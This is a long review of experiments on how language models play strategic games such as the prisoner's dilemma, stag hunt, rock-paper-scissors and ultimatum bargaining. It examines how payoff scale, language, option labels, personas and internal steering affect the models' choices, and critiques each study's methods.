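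Their description of the game is inconsistent. It presents the numbers as payoffs, with 10 as the best, which would make "Option A" the cooperative choice, but it counts Option A as defecting. A larger follow-up treats the same numbers as penalties, which does make Option A the choice to defect.

That follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on ten payoff scales in five languages. The players are suspects in a criminal interrogation who try to keep their penalties low. At the standard scale, each gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself at temperature 1.0, for a total of 12,000 pairs and 240,000 decisions.

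The table shows the cooperation rate in percent at six of the ten scales. Each figure comes from 200 pairs.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×2 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
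| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 86.5 |

Chance alone produces some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the scales among the games thousands of times and measured the gap each time. For every model, the real gap was larger than almost all of the shuffled ones. The real gap was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 for Grok 4.20.

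The stakes, which sometimes affect people's choices, don't seem to explain the models' behavior. A player with limited concern for its partner should cooperate less as the stakes rise, but GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more. Grok's cooperation rate fell from 91% at double the standard penalties to 65% at a hundred times, then rose to 87% at a thousand times, a pattern that a steady attitude to stakes would not produce. The largest changes came at or below the standard scale, where many of the penalties are decimals such as 0.06, which suggests that the way the numbers are written matters.

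Han and colleagues consider this explanation along with three others. The story and instructions don't shrink with the penalties, so they may influence the models more when the penalties are tiny. Developers' training may have affected the models differently. The models may also have learned from text a distorted version of how people react to stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the effect starts with the prompt, because Grok's cooperation varied by 76 points in the opening round, before there was any history to react to.

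In every game, option A meant defecting. A general preference for "A" would lower cooperation equally at all scales, so it couldn't produce these patterns. But if decimals make a model more likely to choose the first option, the result would look like a response to stakes. Swapping the letters at each scale would test this.

The prompts also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, with no neutral version, and for some models these labels had the opposite of the expected effect. Qwen3 chose the cooperative option in 7% of decisions when the prompt called it cooperative and in 80% when the prompt called it selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the word is ambiguous in this story, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner or with the police. If so, Qwen3 may have taken "cooperative" in its everyday sense for an interrogation, which is willing to talk to the police.

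### The same game in another language

The prompts in this experiment differ in meaning across the five languages. In Arabic and Chinese, the payoffs are listed as penalties but the instruction is to maximise reward, so a model that takes the instruction literally might try to collect the highest penalty. Cooperation rates are safer to compare among English, French and Vietnamese.

At the standard scale, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of decisions in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. For Grok 4.20, the rates were 88%, 80% and 99%. GPT-5.4 Nano thus cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English, while Grok 4.20 cooperated more. Each rate comes from 40 pairs, so small differences may be due to chance, but GPT-5.4 Nano's 36-point gap between English and Vietnamese is unlikely to be.

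The language also affected how strongly a model reacted to the scale. Across the ten scales, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 14 percentage points in English and 31 in French, so a test in English alone would have understated its sensitivity to scale. Grok's rate varied by 86 points in English, from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest.

### Evidence for stable tendencies

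Models can respond to wording and still differ from one another in lasting ways. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, mostly over ten rounds and always at temperature 1.0. For each trial, the software labelled the options with a random pair of neutral letters, such as J and F, and shuffled their order.

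The models still differed widely, with cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so at least some tendencies don't depend on familiar labels.

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is, but close agreement between models from the same company is mostly limited to Anthropic's larger ones. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. A new version can change a model's behaviour as much as a new story does. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

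The models also faced different opponents. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per setting, while the other 16 also played one another, with five trials per setting. Opponents affect how often a model cooperates if it tends to reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner cooperated and in 4.5% after its partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 84% of the time with a partner that cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, and about 49% of the time with a partner that cooperates in half. Part of the gap between Anthropic's larger and smaller models may therefore come from differences in their opponents.

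Randomising the letters removes their influence from the average but does not measure it. Affonso had also planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so at scale. The results therefore show stable differences between models when the games are described plainly, but not whether those differences would persist if the story changed.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with ten samples of each decision. In the plain version, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

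Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models that defected, but they cooperated about 40% and 57% of the time in Affonso's mostly ten-round games. Repetition is part of a game's structure and gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, so cooperating more in those games looks sensible. The prompts also differed between the two experiments, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

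Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Similarity may give a player a reason to cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that believes there is a 90% chance the other will make the same choice can expect 2.7 points if it cooperates and 1.4 if it defects. Whether a rational player should think this way is controversial, because its choice doesn't cause the other player's.

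Some of the models also cooperated significantly less when the prompt presented the score in terms of differences between the players instead of similarities. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated in some runs when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that came from random noise.

Other results in the same experiments suggest stability. When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the language models mostly adapted as a formal model of similarity-based reasoning predicted, and some behaved consistently across different games and framings. But GPT-5.4 mini's choices were consistent because it tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it defected at every level of similarity, including 100%.

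### Which changes matter most

The table gives an example of each kind of change, usually from the model that responded most. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different games and models, and because some effects were larger in particular settings.

| What changed | Difference in cooperation, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger wording instead of neutral wording | up to 80 | Kořínek and Štekerová |
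| Scale of the payoffs | 64 (Grok 4.20, average over five languages) | Han and colleagues |
| Topic of the story | 49 (Llama 3.3 70B) | Robinson and Burden |
| Moral story instead of neutral version | 48 (GPT-4o) | Backmann and colleagues |
| English instead of Vietnamese | 36 (GPT-5.4 Nano, standard scale) | Han and colleagues |
| Allies instead of enemies | 28 (GPT-4o) | Robinson and Burden |
| Positive wording instead of neutral wording | 4 to 9 | Kořínek and Štekerová |
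| Paraphrase of the same story | about 2 | Backmann and colleagues |

Changes to who the other player seems to be, or to what seems to be at stake, generally have larger effects than rewording. Many of these changes could affect a sensible player too, so they are weak evidence that a model has misunderstood the game. The effects of payoff scale and language are harder to explain as sensible play, and more worrying for anyone who wants to train a habit on small English-language games with round numbers.

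Newer models are not reliably less sensitive. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than GPT-3.5's did, but the wording about hunger strongly affected Llama 3.3 and barely affected the older Llama 3.2. Grok 4.20, a 2026 model, had the largest response to payoff scale.

The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is mixed. In the moral stories, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 changed less than most other models, but o3-mini changed more than three models without reasoning. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from the same developer. R1 cooperated less than V3 in both versions, but the moral stories raised its score by 14.6 points, almost as much as the 17.1 points for V3. Reasoning may therefore have lowered cooperation overall without making the model much less sensitive to the story.

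Low sensitivity in that experiment is also ambiguous. Defecting always earned more, so a model that defected out of habit would look the same as one that had worked out the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues offer better evidence that reasoning helps, since their models followed the formal predictions more closely at higher reasoning effort. The experiment on payoff scale doesn't settle the question for the most capable systems, because Grok 4.20 ran without reasoning and four of the other five models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5.4 Nano.

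## Whether models respond to the payoffs: altered games and measurements inside the model

Researchers can also change a game's payoffs while keeping its familiar look, which is the reverse of rewording it. A model that works from the payoffs should then change its choice, while one that repeats the usual advice about the game should not. The experiments below concern either cooperative restraint or general skill at games, and none of them offered a binding commitment.

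### A prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs swapped

In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) gave two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, an ordinary and a flipped version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the flipped version, with A's years in prison listed before B's.

| | B "cooperates" | B "defects" |
|---|---|---|
| **A "cooperates"** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
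| **A "defects"** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game swaps the usual roles of "cooperating" and "defecting", because the numbers look like the usual ones but lower is better. A does better by "cooperating" whatever B does (3 years instead of 5, or 0 instead of 1), yet both players prefer the one year each they get if both "defect" to the three years each they get if both "cooperate".

Ong recorded the opening move in 20 runs per condition, under three wordings. One named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Another omitted the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A neutral one described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model chose "defect" (or Y), first with the ordinary payoffs and then with the flipped ones.

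| Model | Named game | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 0 → 35 | 5 → 100 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 70 | 25 → 70 |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 11 → 75 |
| Mistral-Nemo, answer only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 90 |

A player who hopes to start a run of mutual cooperation should say "cooperate" in the ordinary game and "defect" in the flipped one. A player who cares only about the current round should do the reverse, so choosing "cooperate" in the flipped game is not a mistake in itself. But either player should change their answer when the game is flipped, and the choice stayed the same.

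The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying what they knew about the ordinary version of the game. When the game was named, both proposed tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, because it works well in the ordinary version. When Ong removed the name, GPT-4o still recognised the game, and in one run it wrote that a lone defector goes free, the opposite of the rule in its prompt. This explanation is simpler than the one that would defend the models, which is that a player who expects the partner to follow the word, and who cooperates only with cooperators, would say "cooperate" both times.

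The neutral wording changed the labels, the story and the stakes together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Ong also suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's assumptions, because GPT-4o shifted less when it reasoned first. That comparison is 7 runs against 14, and it reverses under the neutral wording.

### Stag-hunt payoffs under the old names

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) varied payoffs and labels separately, covering all four cells of the test described earlier. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 1. In its stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays 6 each and a lone defector gets only 4. Each game appeared both with the options "Cooperate" and "Defect" and with "Stag" and "Hare". The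 prompt never named the game.

The table shows a model's average points over 16 rounds against a copy of itself, in five repetitions with a plain prompt.

| Model | Dilemma, "Cooperate"/"Defect" | Dilemma, "Stag"/"Hare" | Stag hunt, "Cooperate"/"Defect" | Stag hunt, "Stag"/"Hare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 41 | 84 | 72 |
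| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |

The paper's captions swap the second and fourth columns. This must be a mistake, because two players can't both earn 96 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where 16 rounds of mutual cooperation earn each of them 64.

The strongest models could have scored 96 while ignoring the new payoffs, although Georgousis and colleagues treat those scores as a sign that the models understood the new incentives. A model that cooperates in every round earns 16 × 4 = 64 points in the first game and 16 × 6 = 96 in the second without changing any of its choices.

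Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking clearly responded to the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma it scored 32 points, which is what constant mutual defection earns, and it scored almost the same when the options had hunting names. With stag-hunt payoffs it cooperated far more under both sets of names. Its lower stag-hunt score with "Cooperate" and "Defect" might mean that the familiar words made it cooperate less, but scores varied widely between repetitions, and with a prompt that asked for several perspectives it scored higher with those words than with the hunting names (88 points against 68).

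DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the safe option even when the payoffs favoured cooperating. In this stag hunt, cooperating is better whenever the chance that the partner cooperates is above one in three, so even a fairly pessimistic player should cooperate.

Even the steady cooperators adjusted their play against a program that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 29.8 points against it. Always defecting would have earned 32 and always cooperating 16, so Claude must have defected in nearly every round. Mistral Large earned 24.2, which corresponds to defecting about half the time.

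### Rock-paper-scissors with one outcome tripled

Georgousis and colleagues also altered rock-paper-scissors, a game in which players can't benefit from cooperating because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time. In the altered version, beating rock with paper is worth 3 points instead of 1.

If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then on average rock earns *s* − 3*p*, paper earns 3*r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. These are equal only when *r* and *p* are one fifth and *s* is three fifths, so in the new equilibrium players choose scissors 60% of the time, even though the only outcome that changed is rock against paper. A player who still chooses each move a third of the time loses an average of two thirds of a point per round to someone who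 always plays paper, or 16 points over the experiment's 24 rounds.

Many of the models still played each move close to a third of the time. Their total scores against other models also stayed near zero, but this is weak evidence of how well they played, because two players who make the same mistake break even. In another version, the experimenters reversed which move beats which, so that scissors beat rock. The Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models coped fairly well, while Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 adapted later and less consistently.

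### Removing the words one step at a time

The most detailed evidence on labels comes from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026). They had four models from 2024 play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own total payoff, named the game, and mentioned that both players defect in equilibrium. The models had to answer with one word.

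Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then removed one familiar feature at a time. The table shows how often player A cooperated, in percent.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mention of the equilibrium removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Name of the game removed as well | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled, plus one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
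| Options renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The last step changed only the labels, and cooperation among the three larger models fell by 42 to 64 percentage points. The earlier steps had barely affected these models.

Llama 3 8B's defection must have depended on recognising the prisoner's dilemma rather than on comparing the payoffs. It defected almost always when the game was named, which made it seem the only model that followed the payoffs. It cooperated in about half the rounds when the name was removed, and in every round when the payoffs were also rescaled. An affine rescaling doesn't change the game, so a model that compared the payoffs would have kept defecting.

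Each average for "Circle" and "Square" comes from only three to five games, and the results varied a lot between games. When the experimenters made Qwen2.5 72B give its most probable answer every time instead of sampling, it chose "Circle", the cooperative option, in all 50 rounds, while Qwen2.5 32B chose it in 8%. "Circle" always stood for cooperating in this game, so a bias toward that word could also have affected the averages. In Affonso's experiments, some newer models cooperated about 70% of the time even when the options were labelled with random letters.

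Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call full cooperation a failure to play the Nash equilibrium, by which they mean the equilibrium of a single round. With the original payoffs, two players who cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 points each, while two who defect earn 50 each. When a game repeats and the players don't know when it will end, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium too. The label "Cooperate" may then work as a focal point, because two copies of a model that both see it may each expect the other to choose it, whereas "Circle" gives them no reason to expect this. The experiment can't rule this out because it never changed the labels while keeping the partner's moves fixed in advance.

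The larger models did respond to a partner who defected. When one of them played the named game with Llama 3 8B, the pair settled into mutual defection almost at once, and the larger model cooperated in at most two or three of the 50 rounds on average. The wording seems to have determined these models' opening moves and their play with a cooperative partner, but not their play after a partner defected.

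Asking for chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, also weakened the effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure play by its distance from equilibrium, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. With one-word answers, the three larger models all scored 2.00. With chain of thought, Llama 3 70B scored 0.00, Qwen2.5 72B 0.29 and Qwen2.5 32B 0.44, although the results for the two Qwen models varied between games. The prompts still used the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", but they also still included the remark that both players defect in equilibrium. The experimenters tested prompts without this remark only with one-word answers, so the models may have reasoned from the payoffs or merely repeated the remark.

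### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

If models can work out equilibria but familiar words keep them from doing so, they should find equilibria in games without those words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs, all with options called "Circle" and "Square". Qwen2.5 72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none.

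Success depended on the type of game. In six games, each player had one option that was better whatever the other did, and individual and joint interest did not conflict. Qwen2.5 72B played essentially all of these correctly. In the 12 games whose only equilibrium requires choosing at random, no model came within 0.1 of the equilibrium under ordinary sampling. A low distance from equilibrium doesn't prove skill. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, some pairs alternated between heads and tails, so they matched the equilibrium frequencies perfectly while the same player won every round.

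Six of the random games were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in at most 1% of rounds in these, and the other two large models in 4% to 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that no model locks into cooperation without the familiar words. In their own data, however, Llama 3 8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in one of the dilemmas. The cooperative option there was again "Circle", so this may have been a preference for the word.

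The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma also doesn't test wording alone, because the payoffs differ. In four of the six random dilemmas, player A gains only 1 point per round if both players cooperate instead of defecting, compared with 4 in the disguised prisoner's dilemma. A player who weighs the long-run value of cooperation should therefore cooperate less in the random games. That may be why Qwen2.5 72B cooperated about half the time in the disguised prisoner's dilemma and almost never in the random games, although the labels were the same. If so, the model was responding to the payoffs, at least once the loaded words were gone.

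### Reading a model's leaning layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a logit lens to find out how the wording affects the processing inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, the model's working state at that point in the text, and changes it. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a probability for every possible next word. A logit lens applies this calculation after each layer to see which word would be most probable if the model stopped there.

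The experimenters looked only at the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", rescaled to add up to 100%. They averaged them over 50 prompts with an invented history in which both players had defected in every round.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the reading favoured "Defect" through the first 24. It then rose steeply (the "late surge") to 95% for "Cooperate" just before the last layer, which lowered it to 39%. Llama 3 70B had a similar surge to 97% but ended at 82%. In Qwen2.5 72B, the reading strongly favoured "Defect" in the middle layers, rose to 97% for "Cooperate" near the end, and finished at 59%.

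The surge appeared in Llama 3 8B under all four prompts that used "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not with "Circle" and "Square", either in the disguised prisoner's dilemma or in the six random games the experimenters examined. An earlier version of the measurement also found the surge in the base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant, and there the last layer didn't lower the reading again. The model therefore probably learned to associate the game's vocabulary with cooperating from its pretraining text, not from a developer's efforts to make it agreeable.

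It is much less certain that the surge decides how a model plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final readings (39%, 82% and 59%) rank the three models in the same order as their play with chain of thought. On their scale, a distance of 0.00 means equilibrium play, which here is mutual defection, but they describe Llama 3 70B, at 0.00, as fully cooperative. The model with the most cooperative reading therefore defected most consistently. The readings fit one-word answers somewhat better, since the two larger models always cooperated and the smallest rarely did, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

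Llama 3 8B's lens readings hardly changed when the game's name was removed and the payoffs were doubled, ending between 36% and 39% in all four conditions, while its actual cooperation went from 2% to 100%. The lens didn't detect whatever caused that reversal. One reason may be that the lens prompts differed from the ones used in play. They left out the formatting that tells the model it is in a conversation, and they asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the next word would not normally be either of the two moves the lens compared. In a sample continuation, the model wrote "Please respond with your answer".

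### Clamping one internal direction

A correlation inside a model doesn't show what causes its choices, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened, though only in Llama 3 8B. They had compared the model's state on contrasting prompts to extract a "direction", which is a pattern across the model's internal numbers that can be present in varying amounts. They then clamped this direction, meaning they replaced the amount of the pattern with a value they chose, at a single layer and a single position in the text.

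As the value increased from −30 to +30 in twenty steps, the probability of "Cooperate" relative to "Defect" rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's text stayed fluent. Adding the direction everywhere in the text, at three layers, also shifted the choice, but at high strengths the model produced only repetition.

This is good evidence that the intervention can shift the balance between two words, but weaker evidence that the experimenters found the mechanism behind cooperation. When they repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a direction almost unrelated to the original, and clamping it had much less effect. They take this to show that the original is special, but clamping random directions sometimes had a large effect too. One moved the probability of "Cooperate" from 86% at −30 to 4% at +30, a swing nearly as big as the original's. The swing runs the opposite way,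 but that matters little because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The paper gives only the end points for the random directions, so we can't tell whether their effects were as smooth as the original's.

The direction doesn't seem to represent cooperation in general either. In the stag hunt, the same setting that had pushed the model toward "Cooperate" pushed it toward "Hare", which gives up joint gains. The experimenters also measured word probabilities rather than the moves the model made. At the most cooperative setting, the model's text began with "Please make a decision" rather than a move, so nobody knows whether a clamped model would have played the 50 rounds differently.

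The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" strongly affected how three models from 2024 played when they had to answer immediately, and something inside the smallest model reacted to those words. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that the words trigger a circuit that suppresses equilibrium play, particularly because the random games revealed little skill at equilibrium play for a circuit to suppress.

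### What models register about an opponent, and what they do with it

Some of what models need for strategic play remains when the labels change. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-option games with random payoffs, a simplified form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. In each game the model had to infer something it couldn't see, such as how likely its opponent was to choose option A.

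Sobotka and colleagues trained probes, simple formulas meant to predict the hidden fact from a model's internal numbers just before it acts. They also asked the models directly about this fact. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks. This remained true when the experimenters swapped the labels A and B, used Z and Y instead, or told the model it was a chief executive meeting a rival firm.

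The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the two-option games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own choice. Llama 3.1 70B's choices were only 34% of the way from random to perfect play. When the experimenters shifted the models' internal states toward a different estimate of the opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

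The probe behind the 95% figure may have picked up a record of past moves rather than a considered belief. An opponent's tendency to play A is close to the share of past rounds in which it played A, and a simple formula using only the raw numbers in the prompt estimated this tendency almost as well as the probe did. But the game's equilibrium can't be found by counting past moves. The formula did no better than chance at estimating it and the probe did much better, so the model must have computed something itself.

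Part of the problem was that Llama 3.1 70B favoured the option labelled A. It often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when that reply was A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was B. The model favoured A even when B was listed first. Writing the estimate of the opponent's behaviour into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise the model's earnings.

Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's information about the opponent and the game survives relabelling. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the model's choice may change with the labels, and Sobotka and colleagues also found this when they tested letters. These findings can fit together, because a model can hold an accurate estimate and still choose differently when a letter or a familiar word changes. It might, for example, encode that a rival has probably locked in a demand and still choose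 an option by its name. Sobotka and colleagues used the letters A, B, Z and Y, which carry little meaning, and never tried "Cooperate" and "Defect", so loaded words might distort the information as well as the choice.

Newer models do better on the simplest games. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they compared the models' stated estimates with their moves. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly did not show the letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, leaned toward B. Acting on its own stated estimates would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's earnings in only 8.5% of cases in two-option games, but in 28.1% when the experimenters added a third option.

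## Experiments on ultimatum offers, persona prompts and open negotiation

Matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma usually give a player two options. A bargainer chooses an amount and, in open negotiation, also writes messages, so wording can affect its behavior in more ways. The studies below measure cooperative restraint, for example by the size of an offer, or who gets the better deal. They don't measure commitment restraint, because none of them lets a model choose whether to bind itself.

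### Offers and acceptance thresholds in the ultimatum game

A proposer's offer can reflect either generosity or fear of rejection. The responder's lowest acceptable offer measures how much money they would give up to avoid an unequal split.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) play both roles. As a responder, GPT-4o set its minimum at $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs, close to the minimum that a player who cares only about money should set. Llama and Qwen also accepted less than people do, but DeepSeek did not.

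Wang and colleagues then told the models to act as one of 14 characters, which differed in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. The character changed the responder's minimum by a statistically significant amount in 29 of 56 comparisons with the plain prompt, but changed contributions to a public goods game in only 7 of 56. These counts don't measure how large the changes were. GPT-4o gave the same answer in every plain run, so even a shift of a dollar or two could count as significant.

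Replacing the open question with multiple choice significantly changed 11 of 20 decisions across all the games in the study. The available options may explain part of this effect. In the ultimatum game they were multiples of 5, so a model that would have answered $1 had to choose another amount.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) found that names had little effect on Gemma-7B, a small older model. Players called Joseph or Kelly divided pots of 2 to 10 units, and average offers stayed between 46% and 48% of the pot in every pairing. The responder's acceptance threshold was 1.52 units for men and 1.46 for women. It was close to 1 without a gendered role, so having a character seems to have mattered more than which character it was.

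The language of the negotiation had a larger effect. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku play one another in a version of the game with several rounds of talk. In some games, they added one line instructing the models to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, and left the other instructions in English. Each row of the table covers 360 games.

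| Language | Average opening offer | Accepted by the responder |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

The English games had no line about language, so they differ from the others in both the language and the presence of that line. Comparing Hindi with Punjabi is cleaner because only the name of the language changes, and offers in those two differ by 7 units. Opening offers in Gujarati were as generous as in English, but responders accepted less often.

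Fewer talks probably failed than the acceptance rates suggest. The two players' average payoffs add up to 98 units in English and 94 in Gujarati. If the pot was 100 and a failed negotiation paid nothing, at most about 2% of the English games and 6% of the Gujarati games ended without a deal. In some of the other games, the proposer may have accepted a counter-offer.

Sinha and colleagues also repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the added line and with a version written in the target language. Average offers in Punjabi ranged from 37.4 to 41.1 across all versions, and those in the other languages from 41.4 to 46.4. Paraphrasing therefore mattered less than the language, much as paraphrases of a story mattered less than a change of story in the experiments by Backmann and colleagues. But when the same models haggled over a price, language made no significant difference to how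 buyer and seller divided the gains.

Worked examples can change a responder's behavior much more. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, put six examples with written reasoning before the question and varied how many showed a responder accepting. The lowest offer that Llama 3.3 70B would accept ranged from roughly 10 to 40 tokens out of 100, under the same game rules. Such examples are closer to an instruction than to a change of wording, because they show the model which answers the experimenter expects.

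### Personas that change the goal and personas that should not

How to interpret the effect of a persona prompt depends on what the prompt contains. An instruction to put its own profit first changes a model's goal, so a model that then offers less is following instructions. A name or an age doesn't specify what the player wants, so if adding one changes the offer, the change is surface sensitivity. Occupations are less clear, since a reader might expect a social worker and a stock trader to want different things.

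A persona that changes a player's goal does not change the rules of the game. Even a selfish player should notice whether its partner retaliates, and should cooperate if it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain by defecting.

The best-known early test of this is *The machine psychology of cooperation*, by Phelps and Russell (2025), who studied three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three descriptions for each attitude, such as a "selfless philanthropist" for altruism and a "ruthless equities trader" for competitiveness. The control prompts described a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or were blank. The model played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner and a single dictator game. Phelps and Russell used colours or numbers as names for the options, and randomised the names, their order and other details of the format.

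| Persona | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The personas rank in the order their descriptions suggest. Because the options had neutral names, the model can't have produced this order by matching a "cooperative" persona to an option called "Cooperate". The gaps between personas are larger in the dictator game, where a selfish player has no reason to give anything, than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it has a reason to cooperate.

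It is less clear that the selfish personas' choices reflected this reason. In the June 2023 version, they cooperated less with a partner who always cooperated than with one who played tit-for-tat, which is sensible because only the tit-for-tat partner retaliates. In the March version, their cooperation didn't differ significantly between these two partners, and in the November version it didn't differ significantly among any of the four scripted partners. A player can't tell the first two partners apart without defecting at least once, so treating them equally isn't necessarily a mistake. But the same prompts produced different strategies in three versions of one model within a year.

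Later tests confirm that a persona's effect depends on the model. In the trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, who can send some back. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 with a selfish persona sent 23% of its money in a single round and 35% in repeated play. Sending more in repeated play makes sense even for a selfish player, because the receiver has a reason to return some money so that the sender keeps sending it. Google's Bard sent about half in both cases, roughly as much as people do.

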